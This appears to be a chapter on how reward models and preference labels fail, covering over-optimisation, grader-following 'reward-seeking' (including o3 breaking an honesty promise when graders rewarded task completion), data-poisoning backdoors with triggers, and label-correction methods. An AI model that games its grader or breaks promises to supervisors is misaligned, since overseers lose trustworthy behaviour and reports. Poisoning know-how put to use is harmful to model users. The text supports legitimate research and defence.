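The worked examples assume that the reward model's scores correctly reflect labellers' choices. Real reward models also make their own errors, and selecting responses for high scores favours errors that raise the score. Suppose a score is the sum of a response's true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed, and the variance of quality is three times that of the error. Then for each point that training adds to the average score, average quality rises by 0.75 and the average error by 0.25.

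In this case, the score exaggerates the improvement, but responses keep getting better. Over-optimisation, where responses get worse while the score rises, requires a different kind of error. The errors might become larger at extreme scores, or they might reward something that eventually reduces quality, such as length.

Bai and colleagues looked for over-optimisation by splitting their comparisons into two halves and training a reward model on each. They tuned policies on one model's scores and used the other model as a check. If a policy was exploiting chance faults in the first model, the second should give it lower scores. The two sets of scores agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first model gave the policy higher scores than the second.

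They repeated the test with reward models and policies of seven sizes. Larger reward models were harder to exploit. Policies trained with small reward models eventually received low scores from the largest one.

The test can't detect errors that both reward models share. Both halves of the data came from the same labellers, so if those labellers preferred replies with dead web links, both models would score such replies too highly and the scores would still agree. Bai and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also used a more rigorous method, in which people compare versions of the policy from different stages of training, but this is slower and more expensive.

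A policy can also be over-optimised in one respect and under-trained in another. During an earlier stage of Anthropic's project, the policy's replies to harmful requests had harmlessness scores near the top of the range in the comparison data, where there were few examples to learn from. Its helpfulness scores were still well inside the range. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised for harmlessness, which explains why the policy tended to recommend therapy to anyone who expressed displeasure.

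### Collecting new comparisons as the policy improves

Bai and colleagues thought the reward model performed poorly at high scores because it had too little data there, so they collected new comparisons and retrained both the reward model and the policy every week. Each round supplied the kind of examples the reward model had lacked, because a policy tuned for high scores mostly produces high-scoring replies.

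This lets labellers correct the reward model's own mistakes. If the model has learned to score long, repetitive replies highly, the next policy will produce many of them, labellers will reject them in favour of better ones, and the new reward model will score them lower. This may partly explain why labellers preferred the policy trained on all three rounds of Anthropic's data.

New comparisons do not correct the labellers' own mistakes. If labellers can't tell that a fluent answer is false, another round adds more labels in its favour. Wen and colleagues found that tuning can make such answers more convincing.

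### Measuring over-optimisation

Researchers usually plot over-optimisation against the KL divergence between the tuned policy and the starting policy. Bai and colleagues found that for much of training the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The formula for the best policy predicts this under weak pressure. If s is the standard deviation of the reward among the starting policy's responses, the average reward rises by about s²/β, while the KL divergence is about s²/(2β²). Combining the two gives

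rise in reward = s × √(2 × KL divergence)

Doubling the gain in reward therefore takes about four times as much KL divergence.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI measured how true quality departs from this pattern. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the standard of quality. It labelled comparisons, on which they trained smaller reward models, and they then optimised policies against the smaller models. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the standard model's score followed two simple curves:

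- Best-of-N: d × (a − b × d)
- Reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the method. If b were zero, quality would rise in a straight line, as the reward does at first. With b above zero, quality rises to a peak and then falls. Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed or softened the fall. Adding a KL penalty raised the policy's score on the smaller reward model at a given KL divergence, but did not improve quality at that divergence. In these experiments, the penalty therefore worked much like stopping training early.

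These experiments used a larger reward model as the standard, so they measured only the errors a smaller reward model makes when imitating it. Errors that human labellers share would count as quality.

### When a KL penalty fails

The KL penalty is supposed to limit over-optimisation, but Anthropic's was too weak to have much effect. Raising the coefficient would not solve every problem, because the penalty can stay small when a policy does something very unusual only occasionally. Suppose that a policy behaves exactly as before 99% of the time, and 1% of the time gives a response that the starting policy would have produced once in a trillion attempts. The KL divergence is only about 0.22, so with OpenAI's coefficient of 0.02, the penalty is 0.0044. If the reward model scored the strange response just half a point above the average, the average reward would rise by 0.005, which is more than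 the penalty.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, shows that if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy, yet give responses that are no better on average. Heavy-tailed means that very large errors are rare but not exponentially rare. The gain in reward comes entirely from a few responses with enormous mistaken scores. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the KL penalty does improve the responses, as in the example with bell-shaped curves.

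The three researchers searched for extreme scores in open reward models, and their results were consistent with light tails. Over-optimisation in today's models may therefore come mostly from errors that depend on the response's quality or style, such as a preference for length, rather than from a few extreme scores.

Errors can also be harmful because of where they occur. Fluri and colleagues, in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), prove that a low enough average error in the reward model guarantees a good policy, but that the error may have to be extremely low. For any fixed error above zero, there are realistic sets of test data on which a reward model can have an error that low and still lead to a bad policy. They show that similar problems remain when training penalizes moving away from the starting policy.

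Suppose that all of the starting policy's responses deserve the same score, and that a reward model scores 99.9% of them correctly and the other 0.1% one point too high. The error would barely affect the result of a test on randomly sampled responses. But under the formula for the best policy, training at an optimisation pressure of 10 multiplies the odds of the overrated responses by about 22,000, so they make up 96% of the tuned policy's output.

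### Policies that follow the grader

The tuned policy may follow a rule that differs from the learned objective, which is the scoring function that the reward model computes. Training rewards behaviour only in the training examples, and more than one rule can produce that behaviour. The assumption so far that the policy simply produces more of whatever scores well may therefore not hold. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall a game-playing system that researchers rewarded for collecting a coin, but which learned to run to the right instead.

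Their own study concerns reward-seeking, which they define as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. A grader is whatever scores the model's output, including a reward model trained on human labels. When the grader rewards what the developer intended, a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one produce the same responses. Their responses differ only when the model has reason to believe that what the grader rewards differs from what the developer intended.

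Højmark and colleagues created such conflicts by changing what models had learned about their graders. They trained two copies of each model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded completing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate. Stating a preference in the prompt would not work well, because a capable model may recognise the test and respond accordingly.

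Describing both the grader's preferences and the users' was necessary because a model may infer one from the other. A model that learns only that the grader likes a certain coding style might adopt that style because it infers that users like it too.

The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest and then had to choose between keeping the promise and completing the work.

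| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded task completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version had already broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any of the documents, so the documents mainly made it honest when they described a grader that rewards honesty. Across 14 coding tasks with harmless style choices, later versions also followed the grader more often when its preferences conflicted with those of users or OpenAI's leadership, although the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. The results changed comparatively little during the run when the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

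These results apply to coding tasks and to models without safety training. The grader in the documents was an automatic one for code, not a reward model trained on human choices. Other models may not show the effect. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate it with Olmo 3 and did not find it. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks.

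Wrong labels favour reward-seeking policies, which do what the grader rewards. Such a policy gets the same reward as one that does what the developer intended when the labels are right, but more when they are wrong. It may also do well on safety tests, since those have graders too, so its good results would not show how it behaves when no grader is present. Højmark and colleagues add that the usual remedy, training on a wider range of examples, may fail because a policy that predicts the grader correctly scores well on the new examples too.

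More varied training could make the problem worse. A habit such as adding headings raises the reward only in some tasks, while reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader rewards and doing it, can raise the reward in all of them. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to show that reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, provided the training tasks are varied enough. The rarer it is at first, the more varied the tasks need to be.

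Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework meant to replace such qualitative arguments with measurements. It describes which pressures during reinforcement learning make a trait more or less common. Its creators, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested it on several kinds of reinforcement learning. They want to identify the pressures that make harmful traits spread, so that AI developers can change the training instead of correcting the behaviour afterwards.

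## What can deliberately corrupted labels do?

Someone who corrupts labels on purpose can choose which ones to corrupt. In experiments, a few hundred wrong labels with the same pattern have reversed which responses a reward model scores higher on one kind of prompt, without affecting its scores on other prompts. Changing the tuned model's behaviour usually took more wrong labels. Labellers may also misreport their preferences to pull a model towards their own views, or use a chatbot to do their work.

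### Planted and accidental errors

Deliberately corrupting training data is called poisoning. In the most studied form, an attacker reverses labels only where the prompt contains a trigger, a chosen feature such as an unusual word. A behaviour that appears only when the trigger is present is called a backdoor.

Suppose 212 of 42,537 labels (0.5%) are reversed. If the reversals are random, a score gap of 2.20, which corresponds to a 90% preference, shrinks to about 2.15. If the 212 prompts instead share a trigger that appears nowhere else, every label with the trigger is reversed. The recorded preference on those prompts falls from 90% to 10%, and the score gap that fits them is −2.20. An ordinary test set does not contain the trigger, so the reward model's measured accuracy hardly changes.

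### Corrupting the reward model

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated a dishonest labeller using 42,537 harmlessness comparisons from Anthropic's hh-rlhf. They added a trigger to some of the prompts and reversed the labels for those prompts, so that the more harmful reply counted as the better one. The table shows how often a reward model with 7 billion parameters still scored the less harmful reply higher.

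| Labels corrupted | Accuracy on ordinary prompts | Accuracy on prompts with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

A complete reversal would give about 26% accuracy on prompts with the trigger, so the reversal was nearly complete at 10%. A model with 13 billion parameters was about as vulnerable.

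### From the reward model to the policy

Rando and Tramèr then used PPO to tune policies with the corrupted reward models. The policies gave harmful responses to prompts with the trigger only when about 5% of the labels, or roughly 2,100, were corrupt. This was ten times the number that had pushed the reward model's accuracy below 50%. A rate of 3% was enough when they trained for twice as long, though the effect was weaker. It was also enough when they corrupted only prompts about one subject, such as murder, but the harmful behaviour then spread little to other subjects.

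The policy is harder to corrupt because an attacker can mislabel the responses in the dataset but can't choose the responses the policy gives during reinforcement learning. Training can reinforce a harmful response only if the policy produces one, and a policy that has already learned to be harmless seldom does. Prompts with the trigger are also rare, so training has few chances to reinforce harmful responses to them.

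Reinforcement learning can also broaden the damage. Once the attack succeeded, the policy gave harmful responses on subjects it had not seen in training. Models that only imitated the preferred replies in the same corrupted data did not generalise in this way.

In the experiment's setup, the developer checks no labels and reuses the labellers' prompts for reinforcement learning. Anthropic reused its labellers' prompts, but they made up about a quarter of its prompts for reinforcement learning, so a trigger in 5% of them would have appeared in about 1.4% of all the prompts. At OpenAI, customers wrote all the prompts for reinforcement learning, so a labeller could not have added a trigger word to them, although a trigger can also be a subject that customers already ask about.

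Rando and Tramèr think corrupting 5% of the labels may be impractical. In a small team, one or two people might be able to do it, since about 20 of Anthropic's early labellers supplied 80% of the data, an average of 4% each. However, they would have to corrupt nearly all their work, which would make them easier to catch.

Two studies from late 2026 examined behaviours planted before reinforcement learning, in training data other than preference labels. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), a backdoor in a 4-billion-parameter model worked 16.4% of the time after DPO and 12.5% after reinforcement learning, but results varied so much between runs that the drop may be chance. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning can strengthen a planted behaviour even if the attacker has no access to the reward. In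 theory, reinforcement learning can either weaken or strengthen a planted behaviour, depending on how much reward the responses that show it receive.

### Attacks on direct preference optimisation

DPO has no separate reward model, so corrupted labels change the policy directly. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) tested DPO on the same harmlessness data in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*. When they picked comparisons at random, they had to corrupt 4% to 5% of the data for the attack to work, about the same share as with PPO. When they picked the comparisons with the most influence on training, 0.5% was enough. GPT-4 rated the resulting model's responses 3.42 out of 5 for harmfulness, compared with 3.43 for a model trained with 4% of comparisons corrupted at random.

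An ordinary labeller could not easily repeat this attack, because the researchers found the influential comparisons by first training a copy of the model on the clean data, and those comparisons differed between models. Without a trigger, the attack needed far more data, and corrupting a well-chosen 25% of the labels had about the same effect as corrupting a random 50%. A weaker KL penalty made the backdoor stronger.

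Other research suggests that an attacker who chooses labels carefully needs to corrupt fewer of them. *SAFER* (2025) cites an attack that flipped only 0.3% of labels. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) starts from one corrupted dataset and finds another that produces the same reward with fewer flips.

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) compared 22 models tuned with DPO. In one test they altered 3% of the pairs in hh-rlhf by adding a trigger to the prompt and a name such as Tesla or Starbucks to the preferred reply. This attack goes beyond changing labels because it also rewrites text. The trigger made the models mention the planted names more often, with average increases ranging from under 1 percentage point for Yi-1.5-9B to 82 points for Qwen-1.5-14B. Without the trigger, mentions usually changed by less than 2 points. Larger models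 were more vulnerable in some model families and less so in others.

In a second test, the researchers added the trigger to 5% of the pairs in UltraFeedback and reversed their labels. Helpfulness fell sharply when the trigger was present, while honesty fell much less. In a similar attack on hh-rlhf, the damage was only slightly smaller with rDPO, a version of DPO designed to tolerate noisy labels.

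Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can change a model's behaviour substantially, but their own formula suggests otherwise. For mentions of Tesla by Llama-3-8B, they fitted

log(frequency of mentions) = 143 × (share of pairs altered) − 7.4

Each additional percentage point of altered pairs multiplies the rate of mentions by about four. Altering 0.1% of pairs raises that rate, which starts very low, by only about 15%.

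A backdoor can also respond to triggers that were not in the training data. The same researchers trained models on prompts that stated the current year and corrupted only those dated 2024 or 2025. The models became less helpful on prompts with those dates and on prompts dated 2026 and 2027, but not on earlier ones. A planted behaviour could therefore stay hidden during testing and appear after a certain date.

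In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the pairs favoured replies that criticised AI whenever the subject came up. Models tuned on these pairs with DPO learned the planted preference, but it carried over only partly to the replies they wrote. They still improved on the benchmark for ordinary helpfulness and harmlessness, so a developer who looked only at that score would have judged the training successful.

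### Ratings from ordinary users

Users could also be attackers, because companies train on their ratings as well as those of paid labellers, as OpenAI did before the GPT-4o failure. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated users who could write prompts and rate the responses but could not write responses. The attackers prompted a 7-billion-parameter model to produce false statements or insecure code, then rated these responses positively. These ratings made up 10% of a dataset of 2,000.

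| Planted content | Multiple-choice test | Open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | Rose from 5% to as much as 65% | Little or no effect |
| False financial news | Rose from 34% to 81% | Little or no effect |
| Insecure code | Rose to 53% | 60% |

The open-ended results matter more, because people rarely ask a chatbot to choose between two statements. In open-ended answers about the false claims, the model reverted to its original answers unless the attackers supplied much more data. With 5,000 planted ratings out of 10,000, it repeated the planted content in 16% of open-ended answers. Insecure code was easier to plant, perhaps because the model could already write it and training only had to make it do so more often.

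The main tests used KTO, a method that learns from separate positive and negative ratings. With DPO, the figures for the invented animal were about 11% in the multiple-choice test and 5% in open-ended answers. The researchers call the DPO result comparable to the KTO result, but it is much weaker. They also note that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not test.

### When honest data does not dilute the attack

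Hillel and colleagues found that the number of planted ratings mattered more than their share of the data, so adding honest ratings may not offset a few dishonest ones. With 100 planted ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time in the multiple-choice test.

This seems to contradict a theoretical result in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025), which says that the number of poisoned comparisons an attacker must add grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, provide a way to reconcile the two. They analyse DPO with a simple type of policy and show that reversing a label changes the direction of training by a fixed amount, no larger than 2β, where β is the KL coefficient. To make training end at a chosen policy,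 the attacker needs at least

number of reversed labels = g / (2β)

where g measures how strongly the original data would push the model away from that policy. Honest comparisons that contradict the planted behaviour make g larger. Honest comparisons about unrelated subjects add little, however many there are. Thousands of ratings on recipes and poems do not correct a false claim about the stock market.

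In a related setting, adding clean data even made an attack stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained small models to imitate example answers, without using preference labels or reward models. They trained Qwen3-8B on 600 requests for the name of a bird, each containing the name Michael and answered with an obsolete 19th-century bird name. At most 10% of the model's answers to other questions mentioning Michael then sounded like a 19th-century person's. When they added 20,000 similar requests that contained other people's names and were answered with modern bird names, the figure rose to 72%.

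Their explanation is that in the first dataset, the old names could be due either to Michael or to the task of naming birds. The added examples showed that only Michael made the difference. Preference datasets also contain many ordinary comparisons without a trigger, so something similar could happen there. This experiment does not show that.

### Public votes

Anyone can contribute preferences on a public voting site. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) simulated attacks using about 1.7 million past votes, without testing them on the live site, and found that a few hundred new votes could raise a model's rank. The attacks were meant to change a ranking, not a reward, but developers can also train reward models on Arena votes, and their training data would then include the planted votes.

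### Labellers who exaggerate

Besides misreporting their order of preference, as in the Borda count example, labellers can gain influence by exaggerating how strongly they feel. Suppose a reward model learns how much jokes improve a response by averaging the weights that five labellers give them. Three labellers dislike jokes and have a weight of −1, while two like them and have a weight of +1. The average is −0.2, so the policy learns to avoid jokes. If one of the two who like jokes answers as though their weight were +3, the average rises to +0.2 and the policy learns to tell jokes. When comparing responses, this labeller would exaggerate by choosing the funnier one even when the other was clearly better overall.

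*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that, in a standard model of RLHF that pools everyone's labels, the more a labeller overstates their preferences, the more the result suits them. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that a single labeller can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In their worst case, a labeller who disagrees with everyone else gains control of the policy by faking a strong preference about something nobody cares about.

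A method is strategyproof if no labeller can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labellers, any such method can do k times worse than the best policy for the group. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, which says that a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options, and either can produce a very poor result for the group.

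They propose a compromise that estimates each labeller's weights separately and takes the median. In the example with jokes, the median stays at −1 however much the fifth labeller exaggerates. Their guarantees require extra assumptions and enough varied comparisons from every labeller. All these results concern what labellers could gain by misreporting, not whether they do it. A paid labeller may not know or care how the developer combines the labels.

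### Labellers who use AI

Labellers have a more obvious motive to save time than to corrupt labels. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) gave workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a summarising task. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers used a language model, based on keystrokes and a classifier for machine-written text. The study did not measure how often people use one to compare responses, where a click may be quicker than asking a chatbot. Anthropic also hired through Mechanical Turk, but it collected its 2022 data before ChatGPT was released.

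Recent evidence comes mainly from journalists. *Njerëzit e punësuar për të stërvitur AI pranojnë se po përdorin AI* (Benja, 2026) summarises a New Scientist investigation in which people paid to train advanced models admitted using chatbots against company rules. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that several contractors working on OpenAI's models lost their jobs for doing this. These reports show that the practice continues, but they don't give the share of preference labels it affects.

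If many labellers consult the same chatbot, their labels will contain the same mistakes. The labellers will also agree with one another more often, which a developer could misread as a sign of careful work.

Developers may not know who is labelling their data. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training work, which pays much more in Europe than in poorer countries. A buyer can work under the name of someone who passed the company's checks.

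### Documented cases

Researchers simulated the attacks described here, and their papers document no real case of someone deliberately poisoning a developer's preference data. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), which studies attacks on image generators, calls an attacker's access to the labelling workforce "a stated premise of our threat model, not a verifiable fact".

The closest real case to deliberate corruption is spam. Futurism reports that people working on a Google project at Scale AI submitted so much AI-generated material that supervisors were told to check entries with a detection tool. Scale AI disputed the story and said it removed spam before delivering data to customers. The spammers were probably trying to get paid, not to change Google's models.

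The lack of known attacks is only weak evidence that none has happened. Companies seldom publish their preference data, and a backdoor would barely change the results of the accuracy tests they usually run.

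## Can bad labels be found and corrected?

Developers can prevent some labelling errors, and can correct or allow for others after collecting the labels. Correction always requires information beyond the labels, such as how often labels are flipped, who gave each label, or a set of answers known to be right. An error that every labeller shares is the hardest case, because nothing in the labels distinguishes it from a preference.

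### Better labels from the start

| Measure | What it can reduce | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Screening labellers | Carelessness and poor judgement | Time to set and mark tests, and a team that tends to share the testers' views |
| Clearer instructions | Misread tasks | Researchers' time, and older labels that no longer match the new rules |
| Repeating items | Slips and unstable preferences | A paid judgement that adds no new comparison |
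| Several labellers per comparison | Independent mistakes | Two or more times the price per comparison |
| A tie option | Forced choices | Fewer usable comparisons, and an easy way to avoid hard ones |
| A strength scale | Weak preferences that count as strong | Slower judgements, and labellers who use the scale differently |

There is little evidence on how much screening helps. OpenAI's unscreened labellers produced no training data, so the project could not show whether screening improved the reward model.

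Asking a labeller to judge the same comparison twice reveals random slips but not consistent mistakes. If the labeller slips 5% of the time, the two answers will conflict in 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%, of cases.

Asking several people to label each comparison removes more errors. If each labeller independently errs on 16% of comparisons, the majority of three is wrong on 6.9% and the majority of five on 3.2%. But spending the same money on new comparisons may improve a reward model more. On close calls, a label with flip rate ε is worth about (1 − 2ε)² error-free labels. By that measure, 3,000 single labels are worth about 1,390 error-free ones, while three-person majority votes on 1,000 comparisons are worth about 740. Repeated labelling, however, also shows which comparisons people disagree on and which labellers are often in the minority.

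In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) removed the comparisons that labellers rated themselves least confident about from MultiPref, a dataset in which several people judged each pair. They then tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rest with DPO. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose only from 35.6% to 36.1%, and the unadjusted rate fell slightly. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the win rate rose from 43.7% to 45.2%.

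### With a known flip rate

If every label has the same known chance ε of being reversed, a developer can change the loss so that the errors cancel out on average. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, use

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × L(label) − ε × L(reversed label)] / (1 − 2ε)

where L(label) is the ordinary loss on the recorded choice and L(reversed label) is the loss if the choice had gone the other way. Suppose the correct label is A. The dataset then shows A with probability 1 − ε and B with probability ε, so the expected corrected loss is

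{(1 − ε)[(1 − ε)L(A) − εL(B)] + ε[(1 − ε)L(B) − εL(A)]} / (1 − 2ε)

= [(1 − ε)² − ε²] × L(A) / (1 − 2ε) = L(A)

The terms with L(B) cancel, and (1 − ε)² − ε² equals 1 − 2ε. With enough data, training therefore produces the same scores as clean labels would.

Label smoothing looks similar but has a different effect. It adds the reversed loss instead of subtracting it:

smoothed loss = (1 − ε) × L(label) + ε × L(reversed label)

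In the earlier example, 90% of people prefer A and one label in five is flipped, so 74% of labels favour A. The true score gap is 2.20, but ordinary training gives 1.05. The corrected loss restores the gap to 2.20, while label smoothing with ε = 0.2 shrinks it further, to 0.59. Smoothing can still help, because it stops a network from becoming very confident about any single label. At this setting, the loss on one comparison is lowest at a gap of 1.39, so fitting a wrong label with a larger gap would increase the loss.

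The corrected loss becomes unstable as ε approaches 0.5. At ε = 0.45, it multiplies the loss on the recorded label by 5.5 and subtracts 4.5 times the loss on the reversed label, so chance differences in the labels have large effects. At 0.5, the formula divides by zero. The correction removes the bias but does not recover the information lost to wrong labels. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that their method needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as training on clean labels.

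The corrected loss also gives the wrong answer if the developer misjudges the flip rate ε. If a share s of the labels favours A and the developer assumes a flip rate of a, the loss fits a preference for A of (s − a)/(1 − 2a). In the example, s is 0.74 and the true flip rate is 0.2.

| Assumed flip rate | Preference the loss fits | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 0.1 | 80% | 1.39 |
| 0.2 | 90% | 2.20 |
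| 0.25 | 98% | 3.89 |
| 0.3 | 110% | No limit |

In the last row, no real preference fits, and the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing ε by trying several values. On Anthropic's hh-rlhf, they tried 0.1 to 0.4, and 0.1 gave the best accuracy on held-out labels. But uniform flips leave the order of the scores unchanged, so accuracy is weak evidence of the flip rate.

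The method did well when the researchers added the noise themselves. They labelled 10,000 comparisons with a sentiment classifier, flipped 40% of the labels, and used the result to tune GPT-2 to write positive film reviews. Training on clean labels scored 0.99 on the classifier's scale. With the flipped labels, ordinary DPO scored 0.88, label smoothing 0.83 and the corrected loss 0.99. On hh-rlhf with no added noise, tuning Llama-2-7B with DPO raised its win rate against the labellers' preferred replies by 46%, as judged by GPT-4, compared with 39% for smoothing and 51% for the correction. Later tests on other data were less favourable.

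### With labellers of unknown reliability

When some labellers are more careful than others, a single flip rate is too crude. A developer who knew the right answers could measure each person's reliability, and one who knew everyone's reliability could make a good guess at the right answers. Expectation-maximisation, which Dawid and Skene applied to this problem in 1979, starts with neither:

1. Guess the true label of every comparison, for example by majority vote.
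2. Estimate each labeller's reliability from how often that person matches the guesses.
3. Guess the labels again, giving more weight to reliable labellers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

Suppose two labellers who are right 60% of the time choose B, and one who is right 90% of the time chooses A. If A is correct, these votes have a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.144. If B is correct, the probability is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.036. A is therefore four times as likely as B to be correct, even though most of the labellers chose B.

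Huang and colleagues apply this idea to preference data. For each labeller they estimate a confusion matrix, a table of the probabilities that the labeller will choose A, B or a tie for each possible true answer. The table can represent a labeller who often declares ties to avoid a decision. They drop the comparisons they estimate to be true ties and give the others more weight in DPO when reliable labellers agree.

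The relabelling method was tested on real disagreement among the 227 labellers of MultiPref, with no added noise. It raised the length-adjusted win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 35.6% to 38.3% and its Arena-Hard score from 43.7% to 46.6%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained about one point in win rate and lost one on Arena-Hard. Most of Llama's win-rate gain came from the new labels, since using them without the extra weighting still gave 37.5%. Part of that gain may come from dropping more of the contested pairs, as the share classed as ties rose from 12% to 29%.

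Results on HelpSteer2 are harder to interpret. Its public data do not identify labellers, so Huang and colleagues treated all the ratings listed first as one person's, all those listed second as another's, and so on. DPO on these data lowered Llama's unadjusted win rate from 31.6% to 29.0%, and the new method reached only 29.4%.

The method also assumes one underlying preference per comparison. Huang and colleagues call this a statistical device, not a claim that one answer is objectively correct. But a careful labeller with unusual taste will match the method's guesses about that preference less often and so get a low reliability score.

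Most datasets have only one label per comparison, so labellers cannot be checked against one another directly. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, use the model's own predictions instead. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice, and η the labeller's estimated reliability. The chance that the label is correct is then

w = pη / [pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)]

Training counts the recorded label with weight w, the estimated chance that it is right, and the reversed label with weight 1 − w. The labeller's reliability, η, is then updated to the average w of that person's labels. If η is 0.9 and the model gives the recorded label a probability p of 40%, w is still 86%. If p is only 1%, w falls to 8%, and training mostly favours the other response. Early in training, when p is near 0.5, w is close to η and the method works like label smoothing.

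The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2. AI systems labelled the UltraFeedback data, so Cao and colleagues treated those labels as coming from one labeller. MultiPref has human labels.

| Training data | Model | DPO | Label smoothing | Corrected loss | RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Mistral-7B | 28.5% | 29.7% | 28.1% | 35.5% |
| UltraFeedback | Llama-3-8B | 40.8% | 41.3% | 37.3% | 44.1% |
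| MultiPref | Mistral-7B | 28.8% | – | – | 31.8% |
| MultiPref | Llama-3-8B | 36.7% | – | – | 41.1% |

The corrected loss did worse than plain DPO here, probably because real errors are not uniform. The seven-point gain in the first row depends on well-chosen settings. When Cao and colleagues changed the starting reliability or how fast it updates, the gain fell to between 1.6 and 4.9 points.

The paper proves that the method finds each labeller's true reliability if the model's predictions are perfectly calibrated. In a test that treated GPT-4o's labels as the truth and flipped some of them artificially, the estimates closely followed the real error rates. But the paper acknowledges that the method could fail if the starting model is badly misaligned, because it would then treat wrong labels as reliable. For instance, a model that already favours long answers could treat correct votes for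 short ones as mistakes.

With one label per comparison, no method can identify every error. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reweights only labels that contradict the model's scores. In a simplified setting, it provably identifies flipped labels when the score gap exceeds a threshold that grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A likely reason is that, under the Bradley–Terry model, an honest labeller picks the lower-scoring response with a probability of about e^(−m) when the gap m is large. Among 160,000 comparisons, such choices become unlikely only above a gap of about ln(160,000), or 12. At smaller gaps, a label that contradicts the scores may be flipped or an honest minority choice. A developer can still reduce the weight of doubtful labels without knowing which are wrong. In tests with 10% to 30% of labels flipped, the method's policy was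 preferred to one trained with DPO on the original labels.

### With errors that depend on the comparison

People make more mistakes on some comparisons than on others, but reliability scores treat a labeller as equally accurate on all of them. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, looked for individual suspect labels. They trained ten reward models on hh-rlhf, each with the data in a different order, and averaged the models' score gaps between the two replies in each comparison. In about 25% of the comparisons, the reply that the labeller had rejected scored higher on average. In one of these, a user asked how to study efficiently for a test, and the labeller chose "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of advice.

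GPT-4 served as an outside check on a separate part of the data. It agreed with the human label on 16% of the comparisons where the models contradicted the label most strongly, 54% of those where the models scored the two responses about equally, and 96% of those where the models supported the label most strongly. A reward model trained only on the most suspect fifth of the data did worse than chance on held-out comparisons. Wang and colleagues found that reversing or smoothing suspect labels improved training.

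However, the 25% is not an error rate, because labels that honestly record a minority preference also contradict a reward model. GPT-4 may also share some of the reward models' biases, such as a preference for longer answers.

Xu and colleagues, whose experiments with patterned flips appeared earlier, also proposed a remedy. A small model estimates each comparison's own flip rate from the length of the responses, how predictable their text is and the gap between their implied scores. That rate then goes into the training loss:

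loss = −log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)]

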